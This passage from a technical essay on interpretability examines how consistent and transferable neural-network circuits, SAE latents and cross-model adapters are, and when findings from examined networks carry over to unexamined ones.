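A circuit is specific to a task if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. For circuits of components, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of finding circuits gave the same overall contrast.

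The likely explanation is that the component circuits consist largely of parts that every task needs. Seventeen components appeared in all six circuits of one Llama model, and 14 of them were whole blocks of neurons. Another was an attention head that put 7.9 times as much attention on the marker at the start of the text as on the prompt itself. If a task fails when such a component is removed, that does not show that the component is specific to the task.

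Neurons may be inconsistent partly because many respond to particular words or numbers. Adding 3 and 5 may well use different neurons from adding 40 and 27, even if the method is the same. Describing the circuit as a family, with different neurons for different numbers, might restore some consistency. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoder latents would describe computations better than neurons do, but in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, the latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

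The circuit found also depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one of the methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. A catalogue that didn't record the method used to find each circuit would be very hard to use.

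### Different circuits for one mechanism

Some of this variation may come from the method used to find circuits rather than from the network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. A model saw five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control that sampled words in proportion to their normal frequency. They took three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

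Changing the frequency of the words altered the circuits little more than repeating the search on fresh samples did. In the largest model, two circuits from different conditions shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 39% for two circuits from fresh samples of the same condition.

Their search method tests connections one at a time and removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a small threshold. Suppose two connections carry the same information to an induction head and either is enough. If the method removes the first, it has to keep the second. If the input were worded slightly differently, removing the first might change the output by just over the threshold, so the method would keep it and remove the second. The two searches would then produce different circuits, even though the network used both connections each time.

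To check whether the differences had any function, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with the words that had produced them, whereas specialized connections would have helped mainly with their own words. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave similar results.

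The tests could detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and their method correctly found different circuits with different functions.

The circuits were still not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. No second mechanism is needed to explain the gap, but anyone with only the smaller circuit would still need to know that it was less reliable on rarer words.

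These results cast doubt on comparisons that rely on lists of parts, but they do not explain the failures in the box task, where the circuits behaved differently as well as looking different. Where the studies overlap, they agree that circuits for continuing repeated text transfer well. However, Rai and colleagues estimated their noise by resampling the test prompts, which does not show how much a circuit would change if they searched for it again. Some of their narrower failures might therefore come from an unlucky search.

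### Reuse and compensation

An engineer who wants to calculate a network's behaviour from its parts also needs to know what else each part does. Jack Merullo and two colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same attention heads for two tasks, naming the recipient in a sentence and naming the colour of an object in a list. According to Li and Subramani, the two circuits shared 78% of their heads. Merullo's team took the overlap as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

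If that is right, someone who has characterized the shared heads on one task can predict most of the circuit for the other, much as an engineer who understands one amplifier stage can recognize it in another radio. Li and Subramani object that two tasks can share components just because every task needs them. In their experiments, circuits overlapped heavily even between addition and science questions. To rule out this explanation, one would need to show that the shared heads matter much less for unrelated tasks.

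Even when two tasks share a head, it may not do quite the same thing in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on the recipient task in which one head kept its general role of copying the right name to the output but carried different internal signals for different wordings. An engineer who altered a shared head to fix one task could also damage others that nobody had thought to test.

Compensation is a more serious obstacle to the calculation. When researchers remove an important attention head, other heads sometimes contribute more and partly replace it. This happened in the study that first traced the recipient circuit in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and other researchers later named it the Hydra effect.

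Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score for the correct answer and head B adds 1, for a total of 4. If someone removes A, B's contribution rises to 3, so the total falls by only 1. Removing B alone also lowers the total by 1. Adding these two results suggests that removing both heads would lower the total by 2, but it falls by 4. The measured importance of A is 1 if one removes it and 3 if one reads its contribution in the intact network.

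A system can be predictable even when its parts respond to each other. Engineers can plan for a hospital's backup generator because they know it starts when the mains supply fails. A catalogue of attention heads could likewise include backup heads if researchers could state in advance when those heads take over and by how much. Without such a rule, researchers have to experiment on the whole network to find the effect of removing several parts.

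### A quality figure for an attention head

The statistic that Mutalik and colleagues devised for DNA would be a useful template for studying attention heads. A researcher would first choose a measure of what the head does, such as how much removing the head lowers the probability of the correct next token. For a previous-token head, they should also record how strongly it attends to the preceding token, because the rest of the network can compensate for the head's removal and make it look unimportant even when it is working as usual.

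They would then measure the head on many kinds of text and in many surroundings. Within a single network, they could change the surroundings by removing or altering other heads. If $y_{ts}$ is the head's effect on text of kind $t$ in surroundings $s$, they could write it as

$$y_{ts} = a + b_t + c_s + d_{ts},$$

where $a$ is the head's average effect, $b_t$ is the change due to the kind of text, $c_s$ is the change due to the surroundings, and $d_{ts}$ is whatever remains for that particular combination. The average would be the head's activity, and the spread of the other terms would determine its quality.

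For example, one head might have effects of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 in four contexts, and another 0.5, 3.5, 0.1 and 3.9. Both average 2, but a researcher could safely rely on that average only for the first head. The breakdown would also show what kind of specification the second head needs. If most of its variation came from $b_t$, a table with one correction for each kind of text would be enough. If most came from $d_{ts}$, the researcher would have to test every combination.

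Testing a head on 20 kinds of text in 50 sets of surroundings would take 1,000 measurements, but a computer can make them automatically and repeat them exactly, whereas the biologists had to build and grow every combination. Measuring quality across different networks would be harder. A biologist can put the same piece of DNA into several cells, but separately trained networks contain heads that are only similar. Some of the spread across networks would come from differences between the heads or from mistakes in matching them, so that spread should be reported as a separate figure.

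Existing measurements only partly show whether a part behaves the same in new surroundings. Li and Subramani's reuse score measures how consistently a task relies on the same components, and Bali and colleagues measured how closely heads in one network resemble those in another trained from a different seed. Neither measures how much an individual head's effect varies when both the text and the surroundings change.

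Measuring that spread for a few hundred heads would also show whether the biologists' shortcut works for networks. Researchers could use half the heads to find the two or three contexts that best predict a head's average effect, then test those contexts on the other half. If the predictions were accurate, researchers could characterize a new head by measuring it in only those contexts.

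## Shared interfaces between networks, found or imposed

A biologist can move a promoter from one species to another because both species' genes use the same four-letter code. Separately trained networks have no common code, so an attention head moved from one to another would process almost all of its input incorrectly.

Suppose two networks each have a residual stream with two coordinates that record whether a noun is plural and whether a sentence is in the past tense. Network A stores the plural signal in its first coordinate and the past-tense signal in its second. Network B stores the same signals rotated by 90 degrees, so its first coordinate is minus the past-tense signal and its second is the plural signal. If the plural signal is 3 and the past-tense signal is 1, A's state is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 3). A head that reads the first coordinate to find plurals gets 3 in A but −1 in B.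 To use the head in B, an engineer would have to rotate B's state into A's coordinates before the head reads it, then rotate the head's output back before adding it to B's stream.

Real residual streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and a rotation may not be enough.

### Stitching

Stitching means fitting a map between two networks so that the upper layers of one can run on the output of the lower layers of the other. Researchers leave both networks unchanged and, using text that both have processed, fit a map such as

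$$\hat{h}_B = W h_A + b,$$

where $h_A$ is a state from network A, $\hat{h}_B$ is the estimate of B's state, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers to fit. If both networks have 512 coordinates, $W$ alone has 262,144 entries.

If the stitched network predicts text nearly as well as B does, A's activations must contain the information B's upper layers need, in a form that a linear map can extract. This is better evidence than a high similarity score, because B's upper layers have to use the translated state. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) warn in *One Adapter Pair per Model* that similar geometry does not guarantee they can, and cite a negative result on Pythia models.

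But successful stitching does not show that the two networks computed the information in the same way. One network might use a single head to find the subject of a sentence while the other uses several heads over three layers, and the map could translate either result. Stitching also does not match individual parts of the networks, since each coordinate of $\hat{h}_B$ can mix all the coordinates of $h_A$. A very flexible map could do some of the task itself. Failed stitching is also inconclusive, because the researchers may have joined the wrong layers or used too little text.

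### A rotation between Pythia seeds

For networks that differ only in seed, a rotation may be most of what is needed to use one network's SAE on another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on one of nine Pythia-70M models and applied it to the other eight at seven points in the network. From the third layer on, the SAE reconstructed their activations less accurately than always guessing the average would, so the explained variance was negative. McCann then used matching activations to fit a rotation for each pair of models and applied the SAE again. The table gives the range of averages over the seven points.

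| Measurement | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's activations across seeds | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The fitted rotations were about as large as random ones. A random rotation $R$ of 512 coordinates typically has a distance $\|R - I\|_F$ of about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ from the identity $I$ (no rotation), and the average in the experiment was 31.99. The eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations. These two tests suggest that a feature's direction in one seed is almost no help in predicting its direction in another. They cannot prove that the rotations are random, since moving every coordinate along by one place would pass both, but McCann separately checked that the rotations were not close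 to simple reorderings.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with this. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, counting a pair as a match if the cosine exceeded 0.5. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents matched, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If one model's features were a random rotation of another's, a latent's best match among 4,096 candidates would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders match across seeds while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. That does not resolve the conflict, because an SAE's encoder and decoder both work in the same model's coordinates.

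The SAEs may match because they all started from the same random directions and barely moved during training. They trained on only 65,536 tokens, and McCann does not say how the starting weights were chosen. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would test this guess. The match is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found even between SAEs trained on a single Pythia model, though they used larger dictionaries and a stricter criterion. Until someone explains the 99% figure, it should not count as evidence that the seeds share features.

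The rotations do not depend on that figure, because McCann fitted them directly to the activations. But good reconstruction after rotation does not show that the features are the same either. McCann also studied a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. Its SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, reaching an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 0.98 to 0.99. Correlations between individual latents, a more demanding test, recovered only partly.

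### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built agreement into training instead of looking for it afterwards. It trained one SAE with 32,768 latents on four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each latent has the same index in all four models but a different direction in each, much as a phrasebook entry has one meaning but different words in each language.

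The four models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first cut it into short stretches on which all four tokenizers agree. For each stretch, the SAE uses 128 latents. Half the time the four models choose them jointly, and otherwise one model, picked at random, chooses for all four. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from falling out of use, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}),$$

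where $E$ is the relative squared error, $\hat{x}_m$ reconstructs model $m$'s activations from its own latents, and $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$ reconstructs another model's activations from them. The second sum covers the 12 ordered pairs of models.

With latents selected separately for each model, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate SAEs explained. Ognev and colleagues removed the second term in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment to find out how much of the agreement came from that term.

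| Measurement | With the second term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the same model, as a share of separate SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained in another model | 60.2% | 4.2% |
| Median correlation of a latent's activations across models | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Four models can therefore use the same list of latents with little loss, even when one model's latents are almost useless for reconstructing another's activations. Most of the ability to translate between models came from training them to do it. The remaining correlation of 0.70 also arose under some pressure, because the models still had to select the same latents during training.

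In the main experiment, where each model chose its own latents, the median correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for separate SAEs whose latents the researchers paired afterwards. When they shuffled latents among others of similar frequency, the correlation fell to about zero, so coincidence cannot explain the agreement. Memorized text cannot explain it either, because the median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which they had not used for training.

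The researchers list no controls that use networks with random weights, so a shared latent for the word "free" might reflect only the text that all the models receive. The agreement extends beyond single words. A separate search found shared latents for praise, hedging and hypothetical clauses, although most of its candidates failed the researchers' checks.

To attach a new model, they froze the existing encoders and decoders and trained new ones for that model alone. Models left out of the original training reached 97% to 98% of the explained variance of their own separate SAEs. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer not represented among the original four models, slightly exceeded its own SAE. These results are less surprising given that the new encoder and decoder together are as large as a separate SAE. The original models still fix the meaning of each latent.

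The correlations are therefore more informative. Latents in the attached models correlated with those in the original models as strongly as if all the models had been trained together. The new model still needed training in choosing latents. A Qwen3.5 model attached using only the original models' choices explained just 35% of the variance when it had to choose latents itself. With that training, it explained 78%.

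### The Universal Activation Bus

A stitching map connects one pair of models in one direction, so connecting 15 models in every direction takes 210 maps. The Universal Activation Bus of Kim and colleagues instead gives each model two linear adapters, one into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and one out of it, so 15 models need 15 pairs. Two small networks, used by all the models, process activations on the way in and out. To translate an activation from Llama to Qwen, the bus encodes it with Llama's adapter and decodes it with Qwen's.

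They trained the bus on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then froze it and attached OLMo-2-7B by fitting only OLMo's adapters on 10,000 positions in unlabelled text. With these adapters, they could match OLMo's states to the other models' states for the same text with 99.6% accuracy.

The researchers also trained nine probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of the text from a model's activations, on the four original models and applied them to OLMo unchanged. They averaged an AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models. The bias probe transferred less well, scoring 0.853 on OLMo and between 0.956 and 0.988 on the original models.

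Another test had a high average but an even worse failure in one category. The researchers took a published tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words and fed it translated activations from OLMo. A classifier reading the descriptions picked the right one of nine categories 85% of the time on average, but only 6% of the time for sentiment. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the information had reached the shared space. It must have been lost either in the translation into Qwen's coordinates or in the description.

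These results all concern models that had passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to Llama's, then used the predicted activations to pick out the right text from 4,096 possibilities. They kept the models for which this worked more than half the time.

| Candidate | Right text found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Kept |
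| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Rejected |

No candidate scored between 5% and 90%, and using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. More than half the candidates failed, so the name "universal" overstates the bus's reach, though Kim and colleagues describe it as an interface for compatible models only. They later attached ten more models successfully, but all ten came from the families they had used to build the bus (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon).

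They do not explain what causes the split. If the models' features differed gradually, some scores would probably be middling. The sharp division may instead come from something that makes this particular test fail, such as a few very large activations that distort the fit. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 model in their shared dictionary without much difficulty, even when they read its activations at about half depth, as the bus does. A model that fails the screen may therefore still share many features with the models that pass.

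As an acceptance test, the screen takes little compute, needs no labelled data, and usually gives a clear result. But the bus experiments used only models that passed, so they cannot show how often the screen rejects a model that would have worked.

### Measuring tools and working parts

A voltmeter works on any circuit if its two leads can reach the contacts, even when the circuits couldn't exchange transistors. Similarly, a probe requires only that some information be present in a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. The bus probes measure properties of the input, not what a model will do. The "refusal" probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "bias" probe separates ambiguous questions from versions with enough information to answer them. Reusing such probes across models shows that the models represent similar things about their input.

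Reusing a working part is harder, because the rest of the network has to respond to it correctly. Kim and colleagues came closest to this when they took one model's state from halfway through its layers, translated it, and inserted it into another model. The second model's upper layers then predicted the next token. These predictions matched the second model's usual ones 72% to 88% of the time, compared with 59% to 67% agreement between the two models on their own.

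The translated state clearly mattered. Except when OLMo was the receiver, translation raised the prediction error by at most 0.07 nats, whereas replacing the state with zeros in a related test raised it by at least 4.8. But the researchers replaced only the state at the last token, so attention heads in the upper layers could still read the receiving model's own states at every earlier token. This made the test much easier than running the upper layers entirely on another model's output. The test also transferred the combined computation of half a network, so it is weak evidence about whether a single head or circuit would transfer.

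Shared latents are also more alike in what they detect than in how they affect a model's output. Ognev and colleagues added a shared latent's direction to the activations of each model and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between models was only 0.19, though mismatched latents had none. Latents for some broad topics, such as geology, could steer all four models towards the topic. Latents that detect month names never steered any of them, so a catalogue could list these as detectors for all four models but not as controls.

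McCann compared working components more directly by training a bracket network from several seeds with the same input and output weights. After aligning the networks' internal weights as closely as possible, McCann used the effect of removing each of ten components in one network to predict the effect in the others. The networks behaved almost identically, but the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69. Although ten components are too few for a precise estimate, an engineer who ranked them by importance in one network would have made real mistakes in applying that ranking to another.

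### Publishing the interface before training

New light bulbs fit existing sockets without an adapter because manufacturers know the socket's dimensions beforehand. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, suggests specifying the interface between networks in advance too. A protocol defines a packet, which is a list of numbers that one network passes to another, and the stage of the computation at which they exchange it. It also specifies what the packet means, which packets are valid and what the receiver must be able to do with them. Developers can then train networks to meet the protocol without seeing one another's models.

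Bagheri distinguishes conformance to such a specification from demonstrated compatibility. Let $Z_s$ be the set of valid packets with meaning $s$. A producer conforms if every input with meaning $s$ leads it to send a packet from $Z_s$. A receiver $g$ conforms if

$$g(z, c) = F(s, c) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z_s \text{ and every permitted } c,$$

where $c$ is any further information the receiver gets and $F(s,c)$ is the required answer. Any conforming producer will then work with any conforming receiver, even if nobody has tried them together. For ten producers and ten receivers, one could check 20 networks instead of 100 pairs.

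Demonstrated compatibility means only that particular networks worked together on the packets tested. All of Bagheri's experiments show this kind of compatibility, and Bagheri says that none establishes full conformance.

The simplest experiment used eight networks with 2,816 parameters each. They learned to look up the value paired with a key, and passed information through a packet of four numbers. All eight did the task perfectly. Four had also learned to give the packet a published meaning, and they still answered every question correctly after Bagheri swapped packets between them. The other four had learned only the task, and their accuracy fell to 36% after the same kind of swap.

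In another experiment, each network had to store four facts, each with four possible values. When the protocol specified only three of the facts, those three transferred between networks with 95% accuracy. Each network could still recover the fourth from its own packet, but the networks had no shared encoding for it, so it transferred with 26% accuracy, about the level of chance.

The image experiments were somewhat larger. Bagheri trained ten ResNet classifiers, and later ten of another design, ConvNeXt, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Packets passed between the two designs met a target set in advance, though only after Bagheri amended the plan following exploratory work. Meeting the target did not guarantee that a replacement packet would be as good as the original. In a separate group of classifiers, replacing a receiver's own packet with one from the other design lowered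 a performance score from 0.48 to 0.36 in one direction and raised it from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other.

Checking a packet's validity is also an unsolved problem. In a memory task, Bagheri randomized the parts of each packet that the published decoder ignores. The decoded meaning hardly changed, but the receivers' error roughly tripled. Bagheri does not count this as a failure to conform, because nobody had established that the altered packets were valid. A useful standard would have to define which packets are valid.

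None of these experiments involved a language model. A packet's meaning is easy to write down when a task has four possible answers, but nobody knows how to do this for everything a language model might need to pass from one layer to the next. Bagheri lists this among the main challenges.

### Common structure or a supplied standard

The evidence suggests that interfaces like these partly reveal structure that networks already share and partly impose a standard that they lack.

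The main argument for common structure is that the adapters are simple. A linear map can rearrange the information in a model's activations but cannot add any. When four models activate the same SharedSAE latent on Wikipedia text, each model's activations must therefore contain the information its encoder needs to select that latent. The bus also must match states in OLMo to those in the other models without changing the other models, which would be impossible if OLMo represented the text in an unrelated way.

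But the coordinates of the bus are as arbitrary as those of a residual stream. The choice of latents may also be partly arbitrary, because the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on its seed. Ognev and colleagues report that three versions of their shared dictionary explained almost the same amount of variance, but the versions could still have contained different latents. In both SharedSAE and Bagheri's four-fact experiment, networks could translate for one another mainly where training had rewarded it.

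On the present evidence, the models that fit these interfaces already had much of the information in common, and researchers supplied the numbering, the axes and the agreement about which latent to use. These conventions probably work only because the models share that information, much as a travel adapter is useful only if the voltage suits the appliance.

To the extent that networks already share structure, a future network might fit an existing interface without its developers planning for it. If researchers have to impose that structure, someone must either adapt each network to the interface after training or train it to a specification, as a factory makes resistors to a tolerance.

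Attaching networks with random weights to the bus and to SharedSAE would help to distinguish the two readings. If these networks fitted almost as well as trained ones, the common structure would come mostly from the text. Lan and colleagues' results for an untrained Pythia-70M suggest that random networks would fit badly, but the SAEs in that comparison were trained separately, and a shared dictionary would add pressure to agree.

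## What recurrence allows one to predict about an unexamined network

According to Premise 4, a mechanism's recurrence in the networks examined so far is good reason to expect it in unexamined networks. The simplest evidence for this is a count of the networks that have the mechanism. Suppose researchers train nine networks from different seeds and find the same circuit in all nine. Exceptions could still be fairly common. If one network in five lacked the circuit, all nine would still have it about 13% of the time.

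If a share $p$ of all such networks are exceptions, the chance of finding none among $n$ independently chosen networks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When nine of nine networks agree, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions is about 28%. Researchers would need 59 of 59 to lower it to 5%, and 299 of 299 to lower it to 1%. Very short runs of agreement are nearly useless. Three of the four verb-matching networks that Sharma and colleagues trained agreed, and someone who had seen only those three could have concluded only that the rate of exceptions was probably below 63%.

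### A sample nobody drew at random

The formula assumes that the networks are independent draws from the population of interest. Pythia's nine seeds are close to independent draws, but only from the population of Pythia models of one size, and few people need predictions about those. Trott accepts that this is a narrow case and chose it partly for that reason, arguing that if interpretability findings generalize at all, they should generalize between seeds of one architecture.

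The models available for wider comparisons are not a representative sample of possible models, as Trott also points out, because companies and laboratories build them for commercial or research purposes. Many share training text and a basic design, and some share a developer. Suppose 40 models, ten from each of four families, all have some circuit. If the models were independent, the bound on exceptions would be 7%. If models in the same family always agree, the sample is effectively four models and the bound is 53%. The true bound is probably somewhere between, but 53% can be the better figure, since one number-comparison circuit recurs across Qwen models and not in other families.

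The formula also gives no bound for a different population. Researchers could not have learned from the count, however many transformers they had examined, that Mamba stores a pair of tokens one position later than a transformer does. A developer's next model may differ from its predecessors in a similar way.

### What a known cause adds

Suppose nine houses in a seaside town all have storm shutters. That count is consistent with two explanations, which lead to different predictions about other houses. If a local building rule requires shutters, one can expect them on a house built there later, but has no particular reason to expect them in the next town. If owners fit them because of hurricanes, the next town along the coast probably has them too, and a town far inland probably does not.

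Researchers have proposed several causes for recurrence in neural networks. The table gives the predictions that seem to follow from each.

| Proposed cause | Changes that should leave recurrence intact | Changes that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A hard task has few solutions | New seed; another architecture that can do the task as well | An easier task, or one with different demands |
| Networks share data statistics | New seed; another architecture trained on similar data | Data in which the relevant pattern is rare |
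| Networks share an architecture | New seed; new data that still require the computation | A design that moves information by another route |
| Training favours simple solutions | New seed; a different scale of starting weights | A training method that makes the usual solution costly |

Several causes can operate at once, as they probably do for induction heads. To separate them, researchers have to change one at a time, as Arora and colleagues did when they removed Mamba's convolution. Researchers would learn more about an unfamiliar model from nine training runs of that kind than from nine more that differ only in random seed.

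### Hard tasks with few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, according to which harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike. That harder tasks have fewer solutions almost follows from logic when the harder task includes the easier one. For example, every network that can both add and multiply can add, so the networks that can do both cannot outnumber the networks that can add.

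But having fewer solutions does not necessarily make them more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, objects that a few very different solutions can vary more than many nearly identical ones. For example, a hard task might leave just two solutions that have nothing in common.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove theorems that partly answer this objection. They show that if linear maps like those used in stitching convert one network's activations exactly into another's at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons must match, apart from their order and scale, provided the task uses them. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has a bend in its output where the sum crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove that bend, so the other network must have a neuron whose output bends at the same place.

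The share of neurons in layer $\ell$ that must match is at least

$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number that a network of this design can use there and still keep its error down to $\varepsilon$. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 600 of them, at least 60% must match.

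A further theorem covers minimal networks, which are roughly those with no redundant neurons in any layer. If two such networks are linearly related at a late layer, the match spreads backwards one layer at a time, a process that Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. Training does not choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends towards the exceptions. In transformers, their results on matching parts cover neurons and attention heads but not the coordinates of the residual stream, which is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' observation that the stream can be rotated freely.

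These conditions are demanding. Two networks that add modulo 113 using different frequencies both get every sum right, but they build their scores from different waves, and no linear map converts one set of scores into the other, so the theorems don't apply to them. Language models may come closer to meeting the conditions, because training rewards them for accurate probabilities over all possible next tokens, which constrains the scores more than a single right answer does.

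Nobody knows what share of a language model's neurons its task requires. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that the share is often moderate or high, partly because larger models keep predicting better, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. But in the GPT-2 experiment, zeroing about 94% of the neurons barely changed the predictions, which suggests that the share is low. If that result holds up, the theorem would guarantee a match for only a small minority of GPT-2's neurons.

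The best experimental test of the principle uses recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a state forward. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks, including remembering the latest signal on each of several channels. They stopped training at a set level of error, so the networks they compared were about equally good. When they made a task harder by adding channels, the networks became more alike in how their activity changed over time but less alike in their weights, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible.

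The experiment's most useful result for prediction comes from tests outside the training conditions. Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in a task that involved comparing two pulses, and found that errors varied less among networks trained on harder tasks. This supports extrapolating from one network's dynamics to another's when both have learned a demanding task, though not from one network's weights. Adding channels makes a task harder mostly by adding copies of the same problem, but the results were similar when tasks were made harder in other ways, by lengthening the delay and by requiring a second output.

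Larger networks were also more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour. An explanation based on minimal networks does not easily account for this, because a larger network has more room for redundant parts, so some other cause must have contributed.

The principle also concerns whole tasks, whereas a mechanism usually does a small part of one. Predicting text is very hard, but there may still be many good ways to do one part of it, such as comparing two numbers. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed several internal structures, yet the group of neurons behind one of the rhythms remained relatively independent in most runs. A task can evidently constrain one part of a solution without constraining the rest.

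### Data, architecture and simplicity

Neurons in the first layers of image classifiers often respond to stripes at a particular angle, as do many neurons in the primary visual cortex. Yamins and Nayebi attribute such similarities to the demands of the task. But both systems also process natural images, which are full of edges, so shared data could explain the similarity equally well. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the strongest version of the data explanation and predicts similarity even between networks trained on different tasks. If data are the main cause, a feature found in one text model should also appear in text models with other architectures, but it might be absent from a model trained mostly on protein sequences.

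Yamins and Nayebi review evidence from language models that architecture matters. Models from one family resembled each other more than models from different families, and lower layers were more alike across architectures than higher ones. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for some purpose, mainly changed the higher layers. Claims about lower layers should therefore be more reliable than claims about higher ones when extended to a new architecture or a fine-tuned copy of a familiar model.

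Even within one architecture, the size of the output weights can change how tightly a task constrains a network's internal activity. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compares networks with small and large output weights. When the weights are small, most of the internal activity has to follow the required output. When they are large, a little activity is enough to produce the output and the rest can vary more, so networks trained on the same task can differ considerably inside. The effect of weight size was striking in one task and hardly visible in another.

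The most worrying experiment supports simplicity as a cause of recurrence. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, selected by a cue. They used ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 networks learned the same solution, in which activity moves along a different line of nearly stable states for each cue, and the position along the line stores the total.

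They then trained another network on the same task, penalizing it whenever a linear map could predict the activity of a network they had already trained from its own activity. The new network learned the task using oscillating activity, without storing the total in stable states. On this and two other tasks, the alternative solutions sometimes did better than the usual ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

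With 40 of 40 networks matching, the sampling formula puts the rate of exceptions below about 7%. That bound holds for other networks trained in the usual way, but changing the training objective immediately produced an exception. The task allowed other solutions that ordinary training had not found. Qian and Pehlevan designed their penalty to have this effect, and most developers would have no reason to use it. But a developer who penalized a model whenever a probe detected an unwanted feature would apply a similar pressure, and the model might then no longer represent that feature in the usual way.

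### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists and economists have a much longer history of predicting one system from another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews *Across the Boundaries*, a book on the problem by the philosopher Daniel Steel. In the most naive approach, which Steel calls simple induction, one assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The problem is that people who know less about the new system have fewer reasons to doubt the finding, so ignorance makes the extrapolation look safer.

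Trying to solve this by checking that the two systems share the relevant mechanism leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the new system resembles the old one in the right respects, one must already know how the new system works, which makes the old one unnecessary. For example, if a drug acts in rats through steps X, Z and Y, confirming every step in humans would establish the effect in humans without the rat data.

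Steel's reply is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare the two systems only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice, and nobody could ethically test it on people. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease. Researchers found that all three species begin to break aflatoxin down in similar ways, but mice then detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. They therefore concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole process in people.

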